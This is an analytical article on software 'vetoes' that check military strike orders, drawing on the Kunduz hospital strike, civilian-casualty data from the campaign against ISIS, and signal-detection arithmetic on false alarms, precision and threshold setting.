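# False alarms and routine overrides in machine vetoes of military strikes

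## What a machine veto is and how its errors are counted

A machine veto is software that checks a human order to strike and can object to it or block it. The software compares the order with the data it holds about the target, the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own instructions on when it may shoot). It objects if the strike looks unlawful, or if the weapon looks set to hit something other than what the commander believes is there. A bad order is one with either fault, and all other orders are sound. Roboticists built the first prototypes in the late 2000s, and the idea has drawn new attention as armies give computers more of the work of choosing targets. The main worry is that if bad orders are rare, even an accurate checker will be wrong most times it objects, and commanders may learn to override it by habit.

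Before the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, people raised the doubts that software might raise in future. A ground team had asked an AC-130 gunship to fire on a building that Afghan forces believed the Taliban held. The crew was instead aiming at a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders). They circled for more than an hour and kept asking for confirmation, according to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette* records that the controller on the ground answered "affirm". He could not see the building, and the crew did not know this.

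The strike could still have been stopped a minute before firing, when the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram as those of their target. Headquarters had access to the no-strike list, a register of protected sites that included the hospital. Nobody noticed the match, General John Campbell, who then commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015). The gunship fired for about 29 minutes, killing 30 people and injuring 37. One of the failures Campbell listed was the lack of a single system to vet proposed targets against the no-strike list.

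Suppose Bagram had had such a system, and it had warned that the coordinates matched a hospital. The officer reading the warning has under a minute to respond and believes, as headquarters did that night, that the troops on the ground need air support for their immediate protection. The target could be a hospital, but the list could also be out of date or the grid reference mistyped. If the last twenty warnings all came from stale entries, he has a decent reason to think this one does too. Decision times were still short in 2026, when The Cove, an Australian Army website, described commanders who must answer for AI target recommendations within ninety seconds.

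Kunduz also shows that it matters where in the process the check happens. The ground controller passed the correct coordinates of the intended building, so software that checked only his request against the list would have found nothing wrong. The error arose in the aircraft. Its sensors, working from too far away, pointed to an open field, and the crew then picked the nearest large building that fitted the description. To catch this kind of bad order, a veto has to check what the weapon is about to hit.

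### From the ethical governor to the enforcer

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first working program that reasoned explicitly about ethics. Their "ethical governor" of 2009 was a separate module between a simulated drone's weapons and the part of the drone that proposed firing them. It held prohibitions, drawn mostly from the laws of war, and obligations, drawn from the mission's rules of engagement. The program turned sensor data into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". If any prohibition applied, it blocked the shot. If none did, it still required an obligation to fire, and then searched for a weapon and a release point that would keep civilian harm acceptably low. In one demonstration, the drone found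 enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The mission obliged it to attack such gatherings, but the governor blocked the shot because attacking cultural property was prohibited.

That module checked a machine's proposal. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) described the same laboratory's "responsibility advisor", which also involved the human. They asked whether a lethal machine may refuse an unethical order, and answered with "an unequivocal yes". Their evidence that the advisor would work is thin. An experimenter played a naive user in two scenarios, and the screen showed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not measure whether such warnings change anyone's decision, or how often the software would warn without cause.

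The design also assumed that the drone could tell a fighter from a civilian. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that even people find this very hard when fighters wear no uniform, and asks how anyone could make sure that the governor gets it right. Correct rules will still give a wrong answer if the description of the scene is wrong.

Later proposals differ mainly in how much power they give the machine. Athena AI, an Australian system, gives it little. According to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), its designers left legal and ethical responsibility with humans and limited the software to giving them clear information. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, sorted the possible roles into tool, coach and enforcer. They imagined a drone above My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers massacred civilians in 1968 until a helicopter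 pilot, Hugh Thompson, intervened. The drone would be a coach if it warned the soldiers, and an enforcer if it threatened to shoot so that they could not disregard it.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard (2021) argued that the legal duty to take precautions will require future commanders to use AI that routinely questions their decisions. They would even have it reject a lawful order if it found a human flaw such as revenge behind it, although most armies have a much narrower idea of a bad order.

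Proposals for machine refusal extend beyond armies. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents in general should reject illegal actions even when these serve the people they work for, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues for machines that recognise when an order may lead to harm and step in. The military version is particularly urgent because fully autonomous weapons may remove the humans who could refuse. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, raised this worry in an interview quoted in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026), saying that constitutional protections in the armed forces rest on humans who would, one hopes, disobey illegal orders. It does not follow from his worry that software could do the refusing instead.

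### Soft and hard vetoes

The person who ordered the strike can override a soft veto by going ahead despite the machine's objection, but he cannot override a hard veto.

Arkin's design falls between the two. To override it, the operator reads each prohibition that the strike would break, with the reasons, and ticks it off. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also enter a code. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop the machine from firing without giving an explanation. Arkin and colleagues were uneasy about allowing even this restricted override and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could only err on the side of not firing.

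A hard veto would be safe against some orders, but people can also die because a strike does not happen, if the troops who asked for it are under attack, and nobody on the spot can correct the software's mistake. Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error, but they add in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, hold that humans must keep the authority to question or override AI recommendations. They were writing about software that proposes targets, but the same principle favours a soft veto for software that objects to them.

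A soft veto leaves the decision with the person whose judgement is in doubt. Lieutenant William Calley, who commanded the soldiers at My Lai, told Thompson to mind his own business, and he would presumably have dismissed a drone's objection too. Probasco and Jang consider a middle course, in which the drone lets the commander proceed but reports to a higher headquarters that he disregarded it. This may deter commanders, but only if headquarters reads the reports.

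### Mistaken orders and unlawful orders

A single fact is often enough to show that an order is mistaken. The crew over Kunduz did not want to hit a hospital, so a credible message that they were about to hit one would have given them a strong reason to stop. This kind of objection is the easiest to act on because the software is flagging a mistake that the commander also wants to avoid.

An unlawful order can also be clear. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot for military personnel, and a user reportedly described a hypothetical commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. The chatbot called the order "unambiguously illegal", according to Futurism's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*. The report rests on a Reddit post and one military source who got a similar answer. Even if accurate, it is weak evidence for a working veto, because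 the user had typed in all the facts that made the order illegal, and a real order may leave them out. One correct objection also doesn't show how often the chatbot would object to lawful orders.

Proportionality is harder to check because the law forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no database holds that answer. Arkin's prototype used a lookup table that compared the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 to 5, with four levels of collateral damage, from none to high. For a target with a necessity of 2, the table allowed low damage but forbade medium damage. The designers called these values purely hypothetical, which is understandable because somebody has to decide what counts as "medium", and two careful lawyers may disagree. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality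 into such systems. If they are right, a veto may be useful against mistaken orders but do little to stop disproportionate ones.

Armies also disagree about which orders a subordinate should refuse. An American soldier may disobey only if the act is clearly unlawful. Grimal and Pollard describe a broader German practice, which requires orders to respect human dignity and be of use to the service. A veto built to the German standard would class more orders as bad. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people dispute which commands a machine should refuse, even if they agree that it should refuse some.

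An order can be both mistaken and unlawful. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) reported that some of those involved in the Kunduz strike had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, though nobody involved knew that the building was a hospital. The investigation did not call the strike a war crime, a label typically kept for intentional acts. Under the law, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A machine's objection may therefore change the commander's legal position as well as his information. How far it does so plausibly depends on the machine's record, since a warning from a system that has been wrong fifty times in a row hardly makes it apparent that the target is not military.

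### The four outcomes

Whichever kind of order it checks, a veto can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The order is bad | The order is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The veto objects** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The veto does not object** | Miss | Correct silence |

The table counts what the software does before the commander decides. A hit alone saves nobody, because the commander can override it, and the strike then goes ahead as it would have after a miss. An override is not always a failure, since it is the right response to a false alarm.

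Two rates describe the software's performance: the hit rate, which is the share of bad orders it objects to, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound orders it objects to. Software that objects to every order has a hit rate of 100 per cent, so the hit rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it.

### Evidence, threshold and d′

Detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human perception, explains why the two rates move together. In this theory, each order produces some amount of evidence that it is bad, and the software objects once that evidence reaches a set threshold. Arkin's governor already used this idea, with a certainty figure for each possible target and a threshold that someone set before the mission.

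The standard figure has a horizontal axis for the strength of the evidence that an order is bad, from weak on the left to strong on the right. Above it are two bell-shaped curves, the left one showing how much evidence sound orders produce and the right one showing the same for bad orders. The curves overlap because some sound orders look suspicious (a barracks next to a school) and some bad ones look clean (a hospital that nobody put on the no-strike list). A vertical line marks the threshold for a veto. The share of the right-hand curve beyond this line is the hit rate, and the share of the left-hand curve beyond it is the false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers them.

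The distance between the peaks of the two curves is called d′ ("d-prime"), or discriminability. It is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's spread, which is assumed here to be equal for both. It describes how well the veto can tell bad orders from sound ones, wherever the threshold is set. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the veto does no better than chance. Lowering the threshold doesn't change d′, just as a sentry who starts challenging every rustle in the bushes doesn't hear any better. Raising d′ requires better evidence, such as an accurate no-strike list or a working video link.

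Even software that only checks targets against a list of coordinates needs a threshold, because somebody must decide how close to a listed site is too close. The building that the Americans meant to hit in Kunduz stood about 400 metres from the hospital. Software that flagged any target within 500 metres of a listed site would have flagged both the hospital and the intended building. If a strike on the intended building would have been lawful, flagging it would have been a false alarm. With a limit of 50 metres, the software would have flagged only the hospital, but it would also allow a large bomb aimed 60 metres from a ward.

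### Base rate and precision

The two curves in the figure have the same area because each shows proportions within its own group of orders, but one group may be much larger than the other. The base rate is the share of all orders that are bad. If the base rate is low and we redraw the curves so that their areas represent numbers of orders, the curve for sound orders becomes much larger than the curve for bad orders. The thin tail of the sound-order curve beyond the threshold can then contain more orders than the entire curve for bad orders.

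Precision is the share of objections that are right, whereas the hit rate is the share of bad orders that draw an objection. A laboratory can measure the hit rate by feeding the software orders that it knows to be bad. A commander sees only the objection and has to work out whether the order is bad. Knowing that the hit rate is 99 per cent is not enough, because the chance that the order is bad also depends on the false-alarm rate and on how many sound orders pass through the system for each bad one.

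The number of false alarms could be large. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. If a good part of those targets become orders, and most of the orders are sound, even a veto with a low false-alarm rate would wrongly interrupt commanders day after day. Commanders would be right to override it nearly every time, and it is unclear whether such a veto would still protect anyone when it is correct.

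## How often strike orders are unlawful or mistaken

Estimating the base rate requires counts of unlawful or mistaken orders and of all orders, and outsiders almost never have either. They usually have counts of strikes and of strikes that killed civilians, and most of the dispute is about how much anyone can infer from these.

Some orders also never become strikes, because somebody cancels them. A veto early in the process would check many orders that lawyers or pilots later stop, while a veto at the moment of release would check only those that got through. The same campaign can therefore have a higher base rate of unlawful or mistaken orders at the start of the process than at the end.

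### Civilian deaths, misidentified targets and unlawful strikes

People often confuse three counts: strikes that killed civilians, strikes on misidentified targets, and unlawful strikes. A strike can fall under all three or only one.

*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a March 2017 strike whose shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart along a road near an ISIS mortar. If he came into view after the aircraft released the weapon, and the crew had taken reasonable care, the order was probably sound even though a civilian died. An order to attack a house that the commander knows is civilian is unlawful even if the family is out. If analysts mistake an empty house for a headquarters, the order is mistaken, but the strike may never appear in any record of civilian harm.

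A single strike can also harm civilians for more than one reason. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and failed to see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video.

A strike that hits the right target but also kills civilians the commander did not know about is harder to classify. In March 2017 an American strike on two ISIS snipers on a roof in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians, most of them sheltering on the lower floors. The order counts as mistaken because the commander did not know the civilians were there, but a study that counts only wrong targets would leave it out.

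### One strike in 157 or one in five

The widest documented gap between official and independent figures for how often strikes kill civilians comes from the American-led coalition's air war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. Coalition data showed that 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. In *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) found civilian deaths in about one in five strikes at the sites they surveyed, 31 times the coalition's rate.

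They picked three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited every site there that an airstrike had hit while ISIS was in control, 103 in all. Because they started from bombed sites rather than complaints, their sample included strikes that had harmed no civilians. They compared satellite images from before and after, and left out buildings that ground fighting or revenge demolitions had destroyed. They also interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS fighters, and checked each reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

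The Iraqi air force had bombed the same places, so the pair gave the sites' coordinates to American analysts at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. The analysts classed 30 of the sites as probable coalition strikes because they lay within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's log. Six of the 30 had killed civilians, at least 21 people in total. A looser limit of 600 metres gave 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 people in total.

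Six out of 30 gives only a rough estimate. Even if the 30 strikes were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 39 per cent. The lower end would still be about twelve times the coalition's rate.

The bigger problem is that all the sites were in built-up areas, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes were spread across Iraq. A bomb in a town is more likely to kill a bystander than one in open desert, so geography may explain part of the 31-fold gap. The rate varied even within the sample. In central Qaiyara, 13 of the 40 strikes killed civilians, but most people had left Shura by the time of the heaviest bombing. Other biases would have lowered the sample's rate. Gopal told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, in *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that a local tribe friendly to the Americans gave the coalition better informants in the sampled area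 than it had elsewhere. The sample also left out western Mosul, and probably missed children of ISIS members, whose families had fled or were in camps.

In the 30 strikes that matched the log most closely, Khan and Gopal found at least 21 dead, and the coalition had acknowledged none of them. This comparison avoids the problem of geography and is good evidence of a serious undercount, but it doesn't prove that the true rate for all of Iraq was one in five.

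The coalition had not publicly responded three weeks after publication, according to Airwars. The journalists had sent it names, photographs and witnesses' contact details more than a month before publication, but it answered only their other questions, not those about the deaths. General Stephen Townsend, its former commander, had argued two months earlier that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. Hathaway and Khan report that in 2018 the military changed its verdict on the bombing of an electrical substation in Aden, which had killed at least 18 civilians, from "non-credible" to "credible". The same year, a coalition spokesman who was asked about the civilian dead replied that "no one will ever know", according to Euronews (2018).

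The coalition's log was unreliable. The nearest strike it listed to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but the coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. Official counts can also overstate a country's responsibility. The Intercept (2021) reports that the Pentagon accepted blame for 50 deaths in 11 airstrikes, but that allied countries had carried out most of those strikes.

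### What the Pentagon's files added

In 2021 Khan published a larger body of evidence in The New York Times. Her article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the newspaper, draws on 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and early 2018. The military judged 216 of them credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

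Dividing 216 by 1,311 gives 16 per cent, but this is a share of allegations, so it leaves out strikes that nobody complained about. The share also varies widely. In one monthly report, CENTCOM announced that the coalition had completed 66 assessments and found two credible.

The files are more useful as evidence of causes. Misidentification was a factor in only 4 per cent of the cases in the Pentagon's records. At the casualty sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failure to notice civilians was a factor in a fifth of the Pentagon's cases and 37 per cent of the credible cases at the sites visited. In more than half of the cases the military deemed credible, somebody walked into the target area after the weapon had left the aircraft.

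The Pentagon probably undercounts misidentification because a strike on the wrong people can look like a success from the air. Video shows a pedestrian who walks into the target area, but when analysts mistake a family for fighters, they record the dead as fighters and nobody has a reason to look again. In September 2015, the coalition bombed the Mosul house of Basim Razzo, an account manager, and his brother's house next door, believing they were an ISIS headquarters. Four of Razzo's relatives died. The coalition posted the video as a successful strike on a car-bomb factory and left the four out of its public count of civilian deaths for more than a year, even after an internal review had found the report of civilian deaths credible.

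In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Joint Chiefs of Staff study, former Pentagon and State Department adviser Larry Lewis and a colleague cited research that ranked misidentification as one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations. They expected military reports to undercount misidentification when few troops were on the ground. CNA's *Larry Lewis* page gives the other cause as collateral damage, in which civilians happen to be near a valid target.

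CNA, the American research organisation where Lewis works, has studied far more incidents. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) used several thousand incidents to distinguish three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. CNA (2024) analysed more than 2,000 cases and identified four kinds of failure, including false assumptions and poor understanding of the civilian environment. Such studies can guide the design of a veto, since detecting each kind of error requires different data. They cannot show on their own how often strikes go wrong, because they include only strikes that did.

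Unlawful strikes are the hardest of the three to count. The files contain no finding of wrongdoing and only one "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. This is weak evidence that unlawful orders are rare, because the command that approved a strike often investigated it too, and investigators interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two of the 1,311 cases. Central Command's spokesman said that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, is not in itself grounds for discipline. Hathaway and Khan reply that several international courts have found criminal intent in recklessness, which would cover some of the strikes that armies call mistakes. They calculate that at least a quarter of the casualties in the credible cases came from strikes that raised doubts about the proportionality judgement made beforehand. Such doubts do not establish a violation, so the true number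 of unlawful strikes could lie almost anywhere between these positions.

### From civilian deaths to bad orders

Multiplying the share of strikes that killed civilians by the share of those strikes in which the attackers had the wrong target still gives a rough estimate of how often strikes are mistaken. A broader definition of a mistaken strike would also count the cases in which the attackers didn't know that civilians were there.

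| Source of the figures | Wrong target only | Wrong target or unnoticed civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's rate (1 in 157) and Pentagon files | 4% of cases: about 1 strike in 3,900 | 24% of cases: about 1 in 650 |
| Khan and Gopal's rate (1 in 5) and sites the Times visited | 17% of cases: about 1 in 30 | 54% of cases: about 1 in 9 |

The highest estimate is more than 400 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from whether an estimate uses the coalition's figures or those from the ground, but the definition of a mistake also matters.

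All four rates are rough estimates, because they combine figures from different sets of strikes and the right-hand column counts a strike twice if it had both faults. They also omit mistaken strikes that killed no civilians, and including those would raise the rates. Khan and Gopal's own findings offer a partial check. They could find no ISIS target near about half of the deadly strikes, which is about one in ten of all strikes, since one in five was deadly. Some of those strikes may have hit a real target that left no trace, such as a fighter passing through.

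### The dispute over whether bad orders are rare

Unlawful or mistaken strike orders might be rare because many people review an order before anyone fires. Analysts propose a target, specialists model the blast, lawyers review the plan and a commander approves it. Pilots can still call off the attack. Before the strike that killed the man with the cart, operators had twice stopped a release because civilians had entered the frame. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days in 2015. If each stage removes most of the bad orders that reach it, very few should be left.

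Renner, who teaches at the Air War College and wrote in his own name, defends this system in *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*. He points out that 216 credible reports or 103 surveyed sites look small beside the more than 118,000 munitions the coalition dropped on ISIS. He has a point about the reports, since a few hundred known errors in a campaign of that size would mean a low rate. But one strike can use several munitions, so the comparison makes errors look rarer than they were. It also assumes that strikes without a credible report harmed nobody. The survey's size matters less than he implies, because a sample is always small beside the whole. The better objection is that this sample came from towns.

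If all the reviewers work from the same faulty intelligence, they are likely to make the same mistake, however many layers of review there are. The attack on the Razzo houses was planned in advance, and a senior intelligence officer told Khan that an ISIS headquarters usually has to meet one of the highest thresholds for approval. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw men opening a gate for visitors and took this as a sign of a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but women in the city rarely went out under ISIS, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. The investigation afterwards concluded that the targeting process "remains sound".

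Review can also fail when someone notices the problem. In March 2016 the coalition considered bombing a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby, and analysts decided they were only passing through. One participant in the approval meeting disagreed, because local custom about where children may play suggested they lived there. The strike went ahead, and the military later accepted that the strike had killed ten children. The Times counted 21 dead civilians from one family.

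Planners can also be under pressure to produce an estimate that permits the strike. Before the 2015 bombing of a car-bomb factory in Hawija, American specialists spent hours reworking the plan to make the estimate of civilian harm "executable", their chief told investigators. The final estimate was zero deaths, but as many as 70 people died.

Looser rules could make unlawful or mistaken orders common. In December 2016 the coalition let more commanders near the front call in airstrikes. Gopal told Airwars that within 15 days the change in eastern Mosul was "like night and day", and that he and Khan documented cases in which a strike destroyed a whole house and its occupants to kill one or two snipers. He gave no before-and-after rates, and the pace of the fighting was also changing, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Still, a campaign with many strikes on homes, thin evidence and little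 review could plausibly reach a point where most vetoes would be correct.

If a force's own rules allow heavy civilian losses for a minor target, a veto that checks only those rules will flag few orders as bad. People who apply different standards can therefore agree on all the facts of a campaign and still disagree on its share of bad orders.

### Type of strike, age of intelligence and tempo

A single base rate for a whole war averages over large differences between types of strike. Most strikes against ISIS were "dynamic", meaning a team found the target and attacked it within minutes or hours. "Deliberate" strikes were planned in advance, sometimes after weeks or months of filming.

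In the sample that the Times checked on the ground, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far ahead as in hurried ones, although some hurried strikes went wrong after scans for civilians as short as 11 seconds. A plausible reason is that hurried strikes are often aimed at fighters who are shooting at friendly troops, which makes them easier to identify. Planned strikes are more often aimed at places such as a suspected headquarters, which looks much like any other building, and more time doesn't help if the original tip was wrong.

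The risk to civilians can also vary with the type of aircraft. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* cites an analysis of Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, in which drone attacks were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks from crewed aircraft. CNA attributes the added risk to other parts of the targeting process, such as planning and training, so the figure does not prove that drones are inherently less accurate.

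Old intelligence is dangerous because people and weapons move. An informant in Qaiyara saw an ISIS mortar under some trees and passed on the coordinates. The mortar had gone by the time the coalition acted, and the strike killed most of a family in a nearby house. The coalition waited for allied troops to advance before it bombed a set of targets in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017. The evidence for one supposed headquarters was a single report almost six months old. The files on a weapons factory were 10 and 28 months old and showed that the building had once been a bakery.

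Software that compares coordinates with a no-strike list would also have missed some of these targets, because the military had taken them off the list. It removed the supposed headquarters because it believed that only ISIS used the building. It also removed a hospital in Mosul, although analysts had seen images of children there the week before the strike. That strike killed at least four civilians.

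In a faster campaign, forces may make more errors and record a smaller share of them, because surveillance aircraft are scarce. During the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, there were too few drones to watch every target for long, so analysts had less video to work from before a strike and when looking for mistakes afterwards.

### Three rates for the calculations

No single figure fits every campaign, so the calculations use illustrative rates. The first, 1 bad order in 1,000, assumes that review works well and is within the range that the official figures imply. The second, 1 in 200, is higher than those figures imply but far below the estimates from the ground.

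The third rate, 1 in 5, is a high assumption for a campaign with weak review, poor intelligence or very permissive rules. Khan and Gopal found civilian deaths at the same rate, but their figure is not evidence for this assumption, because counts of civilian deaths do not measure bad orders. The same veto could be wrong in nearly all its objections at the lowest of these rates and right in most of them at the highest.

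## How many objections will be wrong, and where to set the threshold

Suppose a headquarters puts 1,000 strike orders through a machine veto and 5 of them are bad, which is the middle of the three illustrative base rates (1 in 200). Suppose also that the veto has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. These two rates are assumptions and do not come from any real system.

On average, the veto objects to 4.5 of the 5 bad orders and to 5 per cent of the 995 sound ones, or about 50. Only about 8 per cent of its objections are therefore right, and an officer will see about eleven wrong objections for each right one.

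Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision for any set of rates:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all orders that are bad and draw an objection. The bottom adds the share that are sound but also draw one. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the same formula for an autonomous weapon to calculate the chance that something the machine has labelled a target is one.

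The calculation is easier in odds. Before any objection, the odds that an order is bad are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. An objection multiplies them by H/F, which is 90/5, or 18, so they become 18 to 199. The odds are still low because so few orders are bad to begin with. For half of this veto's objections to be right, about one order in 19 would have to be bad.

| Base rate | Right objections per 1,000 orders | Wrong objections per 1,000 orders | Share of objections that are right | Chance that an order is bad if the veto does not object |
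|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 | about 2% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 200 | 4.5 | 50 | about 8% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 5 | 180 | 40 | about 82% | 1 in 39 |

The number of wrong objections hardly changes from row to row. Nearly all the difference in precision comes from the number of bad orders, so if a force improved its targeting, its veto's precision would fall sharply even though the software worked as well as before. The last column shows that the orders a veto passes are more likely to be bad in campaigns where its objections are more believable. In the campaign where objections are most believable, one in 39 passed orders is bad, so a commander who treats the lack of an objection as clearance will be wrong fairly often.

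### The price of fewer false alarms

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the veto then misses more bad orders. How many more depends on d′, the distance between the average sound order and the average bad one, measured in standard deviations. We can calculate d′ from the false-alarm and hit rates if we assume bell curves of equal width. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average sound order, and a hit rate of 90 per cent puts it 1.28 below the average bad one. The veto's d′ is the sum, about 2.9.

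For half the objections to be right, the threshold has to rise to about 2.8 standard deviations above the average for sound orders. This cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.3 per cent and the hit rate to about 56 per cent. In 10,000 orders, of which 50 are bad, the veto then makes fewer than 30 wrong objections instead of about 500, but it misses 22 bad orders instead of 5.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms with a radiologist who follows up any mammogram with at least a 5 per cent chance of cancer. In their made-up figures, she catches 80 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2 per cent, she catches 95 per cent of cancers but wrongly flags half of the healthy women. They argue that the better threshold depends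 on the costs and benefits.

The other remedy is better evidence. If the veto is to keep its 90 per cent hit rate and half its objections are to be right, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.45 per cent. That requires a d′ of about 3.9, one standard deviation more than it has now.

The veto needs a gain in d′ about two and a half times as large as the one in a mammogram experiment that Swets and colleagues describe. Six general radiologists read a set of test cases in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features, which specialists had helped draw up, and a computed probability of cancer for each case. With the false-alarm rate held at 20 per cent, their hit rate rose from 67 to 80 per cent. This is a gain of about 0.4 in d′, and it brought them level with the specialists.

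A second source of evidence could in principle raise the combined d′ to about 3.9. Douer and Meyer give the upper limit for two sources whose errors are unrelated as the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. By that rule, a veto with a d′ of 2.9 would need a second source with a d′ of about 2.6, which is nearly as good as the veto itself. The requirement that the errors be unrelated is hard to meet. Everyone who reviewed the plan to bomb the Razzo houses in Mosul relied on the same intelligence, so another reviewer of the same material would have added little.

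All these figures also depend on the bell curves, especially where the curves are least reliable. A false-alarm rate of 0.45 per cent concerns the far tail of the sound orders, the strangest one in 220. A smooth curve fitted to ordinary orders may be a very poor guide to those.

### A threshold derived from costs

Whether a threshold is too low depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let q be the probability that a particular order is bad, given the software's evidence. Objecting has an expected harm of (1 − q) times the harm of a false alarm, and not objecting has an expected harm of q times the harm of a miss, which is a bad strike that the software didn't object to. The software should object when not objecting has more expected harm, which is when the odds q/(1 − q) exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

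By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the starting odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. This ratio tells how many times more common such evidence is among bad orders than among sound ones. (In the picture of the two bell curves, it is the height of the right-hand curve divided by the height of the left-hand one.) Rearranging gives the rule for the threshold. Object when

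likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit the general form of this rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for signal detection. Swets and colleagues add that anyone who can't put a number on each cost can use the ratio instead.

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless objection. At a base rate of 1 in 200, the right-hand side is 199 × 1/100, or about 2, so the veto should object to any order whose evidence is at least twice as common among bad orders as among sound ones. With a d′ of 2.9, this gives a hit rate of 89 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent. These rates are very close to the 90 and 5 per cent of the example, and about nine in ten objections are still wrong.

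Low precision doesn't prove that a veto is badly designed, as adding up the harm shows. If a needless objection does 1 unit of harm and a bad strike does 100, the 5 bad orders in 1,000 do 500 units of harm without a veto. With the original veto, the total is 100, of which 50 comes from wrong objections and 50 from the average of half a bad order that slips through. With the stricter veto, whose objections are right half the time, the total is about 220, nearly all of it from misses. That is more than twice the harm, despite much better precision.

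Doctors also act on suspicions that are usually wrong. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes patients with a suspected clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start anti-clotting drugs if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10 per cent, which implies that they consider a missed clot 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment. The veto in the example acts on much weaker suspicions, objecting to some orders with less than a 1 per cent chance of being bad. This is defensible only if an objection does much less harm than a course of drugs, for instance because it only asks the commander to look again.

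The ratio of costs makes a great difference to the best setting, as the same veto shows at a base rate of 1 in 200:

| Cost of a miss, in needless objections | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate | Wrong objections per 1,000 orders | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 18% | 180 | 3% |
| 100 | 89% | 4.5% | 45 | 9% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.6% | 6 | 34% |
| 1 | 36% | 0.05% | 0.5 | 77% |

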